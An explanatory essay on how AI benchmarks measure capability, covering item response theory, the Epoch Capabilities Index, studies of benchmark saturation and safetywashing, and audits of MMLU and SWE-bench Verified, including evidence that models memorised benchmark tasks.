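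The second case starts from low scores. In 2017, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades for 15-year-olds, using 12,942 pieces of information about each of some 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best result for any outcome was 0.23. Freiesleben and Zezulka rejected the conclusion that people's lives are inherently unpredictable, because the sample was small and important facts were missing. Researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families and learned, for example, that one girl with unexpectedly good grades had a strong social network outside her home, which the survey had not recorded. Using a low score to rule out a capability needs the same scrutiny, since poor elicitation can also produce a low score.

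Some psychologists think validity does belong to the test. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the trait it is meant to measure exists and differences in that trait cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat this as compatible with Kane's view, since Borsboom explains what validity is and Kane explains how to justify a conclusion. Kane's view is more useful for deciding whether to retire a test from one use and keep it for another.

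### Item response theory

Kane's method doesn't give the range of ability over which a test measures precisely. Psychologists calculate that with item response theory, which they developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In a common version, the chance p that a test-taker answers an item correctly depends on the test-taker's ability C, the item's difficulty D and the item's slope a:

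p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When a test-taker's ability equals a question's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. That chance follows an S-shaped curve, rising towards 100% for stronger test-takers and falling towards zero for weaker ones.

An item's information measures how much one answer narrows down the test-taker's ability. It equals a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's slope and p is the probability of a correct answer, so it is p(1 − p) when the slope is 1. If a test has many items, the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of their total information. The table shows the result for 100 items of equal difficulty and slope 1.

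| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Information per item | Standard error, 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.75 |

An item gives about 14 times less information about a model four units above its difficulty than about a model level with it. A developer would need about 1,400 such items to measure the stronger model as precisely as 100 items measure the weaker one. Scores also bunch together as models move further above the items' difficulty. On items of difficulty 0, models with abilities 0 and 1 score 23 percentage points apart, but models with abilities 4 and 5 score only about one point apart, which is less than the sampling error of a 100-item test. A test therefore saturates gradually, and a developer can calculate how far saturation has gone.

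The same loss of information occurs below the item's difficulty, but there it may not matter for safety. A model four units below would score about 2%, with a standard error of 0.75 units. Suppose the danger line is a score of 20%, which is 1.4 units below the difficulty. The model is 2.6 units under that line, or about three and a half standard errors, so its low score still supports ruling out the dangerous capability.

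A steeper slope narrows a test's range. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares the coding benchmark WeirdML with the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty on Epoch's scale but a steeper slope. A model needs to gain about 13 points of ability to raise its expected score on ARC-AGI from 20% to 80%, compared with about 35 points for the same rise on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability better, but models outgrow it sooner. Test designers also trade range for precision when they pick items, as the essay *A benchmark is a sensor* explains. A benchmark with 1,000 questions of equal difficulty is precise over a narrow range. Spreading out the difficulties widens the range, but fewer questions bear on any one level, so the results are noisier.

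### Linking an old test to a new one

A developer can use the same formula to put two tests on one scale. Suppose both tests have slope 1, and the developer sets the old test's difficulty at 0. A model scores 88% on the old test and 12% on the new one. The first score puts the model's ability two units above the old test's difficulty, and the second puts it two units below the new test's. The model's ability is therefore 2, and the new test's difficulty is 4.

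One shared model is enough only if the developer knows the slopes. A second shared model, with ability 1, would score 73% on the old test and about 5% on the new one. If the new test had a slope of 2, the second model would score about 2% on it instead, so the developer can use that score to detect the difference in slope.

If no model takes both tests, the link between their scales is undetermined. Suppose the developer runs the old test only on weak models with abilities 0 and 1, which score 50% and 73%, and the new test only on strong models with abilities 4 and 5, which also score 50% and 73%. The developer would see the same scores if the new test had difficulty 1 and the strong models had abilities 1 and 2, or if the new test had difficulty 40 and they had abilities 40 and 41. Running more weak models on the old test, or more strong models on the new one, would not show which difficulty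 is correct.

The shared models also have to fall in the range where both tests are precise. A model of ability 5 would score 99.3% on the old test and 73% on the new one. If a faulty answer key or luck moved the old score by half a point either way, the estimated gap between the tests could be anywhere from about 3.4 to 5.4 units. For the model of ability 2, the same error moves the estimate by only 0.05 units in either direction. An overlap check, in which the developer runs the old and new tests on the same models, is therefore much more informative if it uses models that score fairly high on the old test and fairly low on the new one. In practice these are often models a generation or two old, so a developer who wants to link tests has to keep such models available.

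Developers can also link two tests through shared questions, as exam boards do, or through people who take both. METR, for example, kept many of its old tasks when it enlarged its task suite.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues applied this kind of linking to published benchmark results. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. They treated each benchmark as a single item whose score follows the S-shaped curve. To connect the benchmarks firmly, they left out any model with results on three or fewer. They also had to choose a zero and a unit for the scale, and they took both from WinoGrande, an easy benchmark of everyday reasoning. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65.

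Epoch AI maintains an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as thermometer makers used the freezing and boiling points of water, and calculates a range of plausible values for every other model. The index still includes benchmarks that became too easy for the best models years ago, such as WinoGrande and the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. These no longer separate new models, but they help place older models on the scale, and those older models connect the scale to the harder tests.

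Before fitting, Epoch AI corrects for guessing and for known faults. In the first version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers turned out to be faulty, so a perfect model could score no more than 57%. Epoch rescales the scores so that this maximum counts as 100%. Without the correction, the faults would make the benchmark seem harder than it is.

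Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's index can shift slightly when new results come in, even if nobody has retested that model. Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so a new score for one model can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and with it the estimated ability of every other model tested on it. Ho and colleagues tested how sensitive the estimates are to the choice of benchmarks. Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed them very little. When they randomly dropped some of the benchmarks, 100 times over, the estimated progress of the best models stayed mostly between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 when all were included. These shifts are small for the purpose of seeing a long-run trend. But only about 0.2 units separate the first and tenth models in their ranking, so a rule that depended on the exact order of the leading models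 would be fragile.

New, very hard benchmarks are more of a problem. When almost every model scores near zero, the data come from the flat end of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such tests. A successor test starts out in this situation, just when a developer most wants to know how much harder it is than the old one. The developer can give only a provisional answer until some models do reasonably well on the new test.

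Distances on the scale are less certain than the order. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a gain of ten points is equally impressive anywhere on the index. That depends on the researchers' assumption that scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well. The two shapes differ most near the ceiling. On the straight line, a model reaches 100% at a definite ability, and the score contains no information about ability above that point. Ratios on the index are meaningless because its zero is arbitrary. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on this problem, compares such scales to Celsius, on which 2 °C is not twice as hot as 1 °C.

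One way to give the numbers meaning is to compare them with another instrument. Ho and colleagues used METR's time horizon, which measures how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. Their ability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than Pouillet's agreement between two thermometers, because newer models do better at nearly everything, so any two measures of progress will tend to rise together. Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the index, so they are no longer an independent check on the current version.

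### One number and several dangerous skills

Ability may consist of several quantities, unlike temperature. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, points out that AI researchers measure many partly overlapping attributes, often without a sound theory for combining or even ordering them. Putting models on a single scale requires a relation, such as "at least as capable as", that ranks them consistently. If one model is better at hacking and another at biology, neither is at least as capable as the other in every respect.

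Epoch AI justifies using a single scale on the grounds that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Its *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, only a little above the 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories (1 would mean identical rankings). Epoch adds that comparing models released years apart raises these figures, since such models differ on almost any task. The correlation may be lower among models released within a few months of each other, which are the models a release decision usually concerns.

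The exceptions also follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, in which models work out where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the software advantage persists in recent models, while their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking.

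The objection is serious for safety. For example, one hypothetical model might have an ability of 2 in both hacking and biology, while a second has 4 in hacking and 0 in biology. Each takes a hacking test and a biology test, both of difficulty 2 and slope 1. The first model scores 50% on both tests, and the second scores 88% on hacking and 12% on biology, so their averages are the same. If experts set the danger line for hacking at 70%, only the second model is over it. A developer who assumed that the second model was no more dangerous than the first because it was no more capable overall would wrongly clear it. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field.

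One remedy is a separate scale for each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes indices for software engineering and mathematics that keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimate each model's ability only from benchmarks in the field. A cybersecurity index adds tests that the general index lacks. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a field before it scores a model there. Two benchmarks are enough for a rough comparison but provide little evidence for a release decision.

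Another remedy is to estimate several skills at once. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimated four, with groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, among the test-takers. The skills that emerged corresponded roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and old question-answering benchmarks. Questions about hazardous biology and chemistry fell under scientific knowledge, where the best models outscored every human group. On the chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and experts in the field scored 43%. The lab thinks these results mostly reflect how much the models can recall and are little evidence of whether they can do science.

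Estimating four skills requires much more data. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and at first repeated runs of the calculation gave different sets of skills. The lab got one consistent set only by adding assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Even then, the ten runs split into two groups that described the scores equally well. In six runs the best models had probably passed the average person on abstract puzzles, and in the other four they had not, so a safety rule that depended on that comparison would have no clear answer.

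When people stop running a test altogether, they can lose track of whether newer models still have the skill it measured. The eight benchmarks that best defined question answering had last been run on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* shows people ahead of the best models at that skill, although nobody has tested the current models on those benchmarks. The lab suggests doing so. The scores would probably be near the ceiling and contain little information about how strong the new models are, but they would show whether those models have kept the old skills.

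The four-skill calculation also lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. Real harm may not work that way, since someone who needs both biological knowledge and practical laboratory help gets little from a model that offers only one. The lab tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the calculation did not converge with the available data.

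## What surveys of benchmarks show about ageing

Item response theory predicts that a test gradually loses precision as models' ability exceeds the difficulty of its questions. Researchers have collected published scores from many benchmarks to find out how often and how soon this happens. Most of these benchmarks test general ability, so the results apply only partly to tests for dangerous capabilities.

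### Plateaus and sudden jumps

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covered 3,765 benchmarks for images and text, using data from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark results. Only about half had results from three or more points in time, which means many saw little use after release.

One survey plotted the best score so far against time for 654 benchmarks with a longer record. This gave 1,079 curves, because some benchmarks use several scoring rules. A clustering program then sorted the curves by shape into three groups.

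| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Long plateau, then a sudden jump | 241 | 22% |

A plateau in benchmark scores can mean that scores have reached the ceiling, that methods have stopped improving, or that researchers have lost interest, and the curve alone doesn't show which. The ceiling is often unknown, since wrong labels in a dataset can put 100% out of reach. Ott and colleagues therefore measured each improvement as a share of the total gain between a benchmark's first result and its best. On that scale, every benchmark's best result counts as 100%, whether or not models could still do better.

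Of the 619 curves that were flat for a long stretch, 241 (about 39%) later rose sharply. The figure is rough because some of the other curves had hit a real ceiling and some may have jumped since the data ended in mid-2022. Still, a developer whose models have scored 5% on a hacking test for three years can't assume that the next model will too. The low scores support clearing only the models that took the test, so the developer has to run it again on each new one.

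### An index of saturation

Ott and colleagues described plateaus without defining exactly when a benchmark is saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) proposed a definition in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and applied it to 60 language-model benchmarks.

The researchers found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and two more in a search of highly cited papers. They kept text-only benchmarks with public documentation, clear scoring and a reasonably current leaderboard. Benchmarks from the developers' reports also had to appear in at least five of those reports. The researchers then added some benchmarks to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The final 60 were between one month and nine and a half years old. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties of each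 benchmark, such as its age, its number of questions, who wrote them and the scores of the top five models, and a second person reviewed each entry.

Under their definition, a benchmark is saturated if the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest that any model could reach. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is stagnant, and a later generation of models may again have scores that differ enough to tell apart.

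The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the amount of chance variation in their scores:

1. Take the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅.
2. Estimate the standard error of each score as √(s(1 − s)/m), where m is the effective number of questions. By default m is the square root of the actual number, so 400 questions count as 20.
3. Combine the two standard errors by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root.
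4. Divide the gap s₁ − s₅ by the result to get R.
5. Calculate the index, S = exp(−R²).

S is 1 if the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, is a typical saturated benchmark. The best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%, a difference of five problems, which gives R = 0.30 and S = 0.92. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace its questions to prevent leaks, has an even higher S, at 0.99. But the best models scored only about 79% on it, so by the paper's definition LiveBench looks stagnant rather than saturated.

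The index can't separate saturated benchmarks from stagnant ones because it measures only how close the top scores are to each other. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the top model is always at the ceiling, however poor its score. For the same gap, the index is even slightly lower when scores are near 100%, because the standard error is smaller there. On a test with 500 questions, a one-point gap gives an index of 0.92 when scores are around 99% and 0.99 when they are around 79%. The 29 benchmarks with high values are therefore a mixture of saturated and stagnant ones.

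### How much depends on one setting

Counting only the square root of the number of questions has a large effect. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92%.

| Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (size ignored) | 35 points | 0.09 | 0.99 | very high |
| 20 (the default) | 7.8 points | 0.39 | 0.86 | high |
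| 400 (all questions) | 1.7 points | 1.72 | 0.05 | low |

The scores are the same in every row, but a reader would call the benchmark saturated based on the middle row and not the last.

Akhtar and colleagues report a similar effect in their data. They sorted the benchmarks into five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and then changed the settings. 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) stayed at the same level when they counted all the questions, 23.3% when they ignored size, and 48.3% when they compared the first model with the third instead of the fifth. They point out that the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92, and that most benchmarks moved only to a neighbouring level.

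The index is fairly reliable for telling which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but unreliable for counting how many are saturated. The finding that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated depends on the default setting, which uses the square root of the number of questions, n. Counting all n questions instead raises the index, S, to the power √n, which can only lower it. Any benchmark between 0.7 and 0.9 at the default setting would drop below 0.7 if it had a dozen questions or more, and the smallest in the sample have a few dozen. At most 14 of the 60 benchmarks could then still reach 0.7, instead of 29.

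Neither setting is clearly right. Akhtar and colleagues took the square root to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. Counting every question, the usual statistical practice, assumes that the choice of questions is the only source of error. Leaderboard scores also vary with the prompts and software that testers use, so the real uncertainty is larger. The square root crudely corrects for this by counting a 100-question test as 10 questions and a 10,000-question test as 100.

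The levels also fit poorly with the usual significance test, which Akhtar and colleagues themselves adopt. By that test, two scores differ reliably only if the gap between them exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. The benchmark in the last row of the table has an index of 0.05 and is labelled "low" saturation, although its first and fifth models still count as statistically tied.

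### Age, size, secrecy and expert questions

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of those released in the past 24 months, 42.9% had a saturation index of at least 0.7, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60, but this trend was not statistically significant on its own. When Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one regression, age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Popularity, measured by citations and appearances in developers' reports, had no significant link with saturation after they allowed for age.

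The survey compares old and new benchmarks at a single moment and doesn't follow any benchmark over time. It may understate the effect of age. To be included, a benchmark had to have a current leaderboard and be used in recent reports, which probably excluded old benchmarks that developers had abandoned as too easy.

Benchmarks with more questions had lower saturation, partly because the saturation index itself depends on the number of questions. With scores of 95% and 92%, a benchmark of 400 questions has an index of 0.86, while one of 10,000 questions has an index of 0.48. Akhtar and colleagues' advice to build larger tests is still sound for ranking models, though extra questions that are far too easy add little information.

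Developers often hide test questions to keep them out of training data. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, by Akhtar and colleagues, reports no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and its abstract states that hiding test data "shows no protective effect". This evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Suppose half of all public benchmarks are saturated but only a quarter of private ones. In a sample of four private benchmarks, two or more would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and hiding the data would appear to have no effect. A hidden test can also reach its ceiling as fast as a public one and still give scores that reflect ability rather than memory, a benefit the paper's index doesn't measure.

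Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the comparison is difficult because the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average. Akhtar and colleagues cite the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI as an expert-made test that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure, but scores on its original version have risen steeply since its release. Expert-written questions may delay saturation, but the survey can't show by how much.

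Other features that people expect to slow saturation made little difference. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice answers. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented faults, such as leaked questions or wrong answers. The faulty benchmarks were more saturated than the rest and about 20 months older. Models may have exploited the faults to score higher, or researchers may have had longer to find faults in the older benchmarks. Faults can also lower scores. OpenAI found that some test programs in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions.

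### Why the index does not settle a safety question

None of the 60 benchmarks was built to detect a dangerous capability, and the index would be misleading for one that was. Suppose that, after proper elicitation, five models all score 3% on the invented hacking test, where the danger line is 20%. The gap between the first and fifth scores is zero, so S = 1, the highest possible value. A developer who relied on the index would retire the test, even though its results support clearing all five models.

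If five stronger models score 85%, 75%, 60%, 50% and 40%, the index is about 0.02, which suggests a healthy benchmark, but the test can't rule out dangerous capability in any of them. Ruling it out depends on the gap between the best model's score and the danger line, and the index doesn't use the danger line.

Saturation isn't always a defect. Akhtar and colleagues note that scores near 100% on a valid benchmark may show that models have mastered the task. If the task tests a dangerous capability, the developer needs to know about that mastery.

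### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A benchmark can also separate models well but measure something other than what its name suggests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety.

Researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated the single weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, and used it as a measure of general capability. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. They also ranked the models on each safety benchmark, counting a higher score as safer, and compared each of these rankings with the ranking by general capability. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly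 reversed.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognises moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | refuses despite manipulative prompts | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't echo the user's opinion | −0.67 |
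| WMDP, biology | lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

QuALITY counts as a safety benchmark because researchers use it to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested mostly track general capability. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other.

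The last row bears most directly on dangerous-capability tests. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues reversed its scores, so that knowing more counted as less safe. Before that reversal, the share of correct answers has a correlation of +0.88 with general capability. They regard WMDP as safe from safetywashing because a more capable model gets a worse safety score. But because the correlation is so strong, the biology questions rank models much as a general exam would. A developer learns little from them about a model's knowledge of biology in particular, except when the model breaks the pattern, for example because its developer has trained it to forget hazardous material.

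What a test measures may also change as models improve. Researchers built ANLI, a test of logical inference between sentences, from examples that fooled the best models of around 2019. At that time it may have measured resistance to trick questions, as distinct from capability. Among the models Ren and colleagues tested, its correlation with capability was 0.82. They had no comparable figures for the earlier models, so the change is an inference. If the inference is right, a safety test can stop measuring what it was built to measure well before its scores reach the ceiling.

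A test's scoring rule can matter as much as its questions. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 99% sure of each answer and right 99% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. But on the Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error on which lower is better, the first gets 0.01 and the second 0.24, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Using MMLU questions, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20. A developer could therefore change what a test measures by changing only its scoring rule.

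These correlations are uncertain because they come from 26 models. A measured value of 0.4, the paper's upper limit for a "low" correlation, is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7. The models ranged from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations. The link between safety scores and capability could be much weaker among the leading models of a single year. A safety property can be real even if it correlates highly with capability. For example, models may truly repeat fewer misconceptions as they become more capable, in which case researchers can expect that problem to shrink without special effort.

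Ren and colleagues recommended that the makers of new safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with capability, and that developers recheck this correlation as training methods change. They doubted that written guidance on proper use would be enough. BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, includes unambiguous questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones that test for bias. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the unambiguous questions as a safety measure, although those scores had a 0.77 correlation with capability.

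Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, soon cited the finding as evidence that many benchmarks don't measure what they claim to, though they noted that safety and capability partly overlap. Their paper, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the shortcomings of benchmarks. It grouped the criticisms under nine headings, including poor documentation, commercial incentives, gaming and saturation.

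Several of the studies in these surveys concern validity. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues examined four fairness benchmarks in 2021 and found that all of them defined key ideas such as "stereotype" poorly, so it was unclear what a good score meant. In medicine, a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Other studies concern age more directly. Stella Biderman and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that HellaSwag, WinoGrande and other popular benchmarks date from before people used models through chat. The questions have stayed the same, and nobody knows how the change in use affects the scores.

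The review shows that these problems exist, but not how common they are. Eriksson and colleagues started from one well-known critical paper and followed its references and citations, keeping only publications mainly about the faults of benchmarks, so a benchmark that works well would rarely appear. Counts from individual studies are more useful for judging how widespread a problem is. For example, Anka Reuel and colleagues examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks in 2024. Only four came with scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten reported repeated runs or statistical significance.

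Eriksson and colleagues concluded that benchmarks can't be the only, or even the main, source of the safety assurances that policymakers want. They called for standard ways to judge whether a benchmark is trustworthy for a given use, and warned against choosing benchmarks by how often researchers cite them. They also observed that benchmarks often stay in use after published criticism, and gave MMLU as an example.

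## What audits find when a benchmark is checked

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. The experts checked whether the question and its answer options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the answer key named that option. Such an audit can show whether models fail a question because they lack the ability or because the question is faulty, which can't be determined from the score alone.

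Virology had the highest error rate of any subject, the 57% that San Joaquin and colleagues cite. The answer key was wrong for about a third of the virology questions, often easy ones, so the auditors suspected mistakes in copying from a textbook. They estimated an error rate of 6.49% across the whole benchmark.

The faulty questions made models look much less capable than they were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the full set of virology questions but 91% on the 43 without faults. Using the original set to rule out dangerous capability would have given false reassurance.

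Gema and colleagues also reported that corrections changed the ranking of models. Among the ten models in the comparison, for example, Llama 3.1 405B moved from eighth to joint first in virology. They gave its original rank as 16th, but that rank comes from a longer list of models, which exaggerates the jump. On 43 questions, a single answer separates joint first from joint fifth.

In law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. The researchers took this as a possible sign that models had memorised the wrong answers. The evidence for this is stronger in logic than in law, because many of the law questions are faulty only because they don't say that they concern US law. A model that assumes they do can reach the expected answer without having seen it before.

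Most of these auditors worked at universities. They did have something to promote, since they released their checked questions as a new benchmark, MMLU-Redux.

### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the change that fixed the bug. A model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. That fix has to pass two sets of tests that the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone, and the other checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else.

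The projects' own developers wrote SWE-bench's hidden tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can fail a different fix that works equally well. In one example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), a user reports that a setting has no effect. To pass, a model's fix must produce a warning in the exact words the developers later settled on in a discussion the model never sees.

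OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for the "Medium" level of model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. Impossible tasks would make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it was. In 2024 OpenAI therefore worked with the benchmark's creators and 93 software developers to review 1,699 tasks. Three developers judged each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them saw a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI picked 500 of the rest and called them SWE-bench Verified.

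GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. A larger share of easy tasks could explain some of the increase, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks.

OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen the SWE-bench Verified tasks in training, since they all came from public code. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) also rated the risk of contamination as high. They had more confidence in the quality of the tasks. They checked by hand 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of them faulty. From this they estimated that 25 to 50 tasks, or 5% to 10% of the benchmark, were faulty.

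### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were causing the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%).

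| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 audited | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check for features the description omits | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

*OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, an article on the news site The Decoder, wrongly applied the 59.4% fault rate to the whole benchmark, which would mean 297 faulty tasks. OpenAI had audited tasks that models often failed, and faulty tasks are more common among those, just as errors in MMLU were more common in virology than in other subjects.

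The audit found faults in 16.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The true share may be higher, because the reviewers did not examine 362 of the tasks. Tasks that models solve every time are unlikely to have overly strict tests, but they could easily have tests that accept wrong solutions.

Even for hard tasks, auditors disagree about what counts as a fault. Brand and Denain judged strictly to get an upper bound but rejected only 35% of the tasks they checked, while OpenAI's engineers rejected 59% of theirs. The two groups checked different selections of tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", next to the older estimate of 5% to 10%.

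Eighty-two faulty tasks survived the 2024 review, even though a single objection was enough to remove a task. Reviewers can miss a hidden requirement when they read a task that nobody has tried to solve. Two years later, OpenAI could start from the tasks that a strong model kept failing.

### Models that recite the answer

Models passed some of the 82 faulty tasks. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the software involved, had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

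OpenAI then tested whether its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized any of the benchmark. It gave another model, GPT-5, each task's description, hidden tests and original fix, and had it question the three models for up to 15 turns. A further model judged how much task-specific detail each response revealed. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its questions.

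All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 supplied the exact fix when given part of one sentence from a bug report. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix from little more than its ID number.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite. The 31 near-impossible tasks are better evidence that training exposure raised scores, though a model might have guessed a few of the hidden requirements.

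The leaks raised scores and the strict tests lowered them, so a score of 80% could overstate or understate a model's ability. OpenAI concluded that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It stopped reporting them and asked other developers to do the same.

OpenAI had mixed interests in this audit. It admitted faults in a dataset it had helped to make and listed its own model among the contaminated ones, but it also competes with the other companies on the leaderboard. The Decoder suggested a strategic motive, since a leaked benchmark can make rivals look better, especially those that publish their models openly. This is a reason to have outsiders check the audit, and they can check its findings about faulty tests because the tasks and tests are public.

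### A successor with the same faults

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Its main reason was that Pro's tasks appeared to have leaked less into training data. When OpenAI questioned models about them, it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation, and no model recited a complete fix. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would also switch to Pro for its public dashboard.

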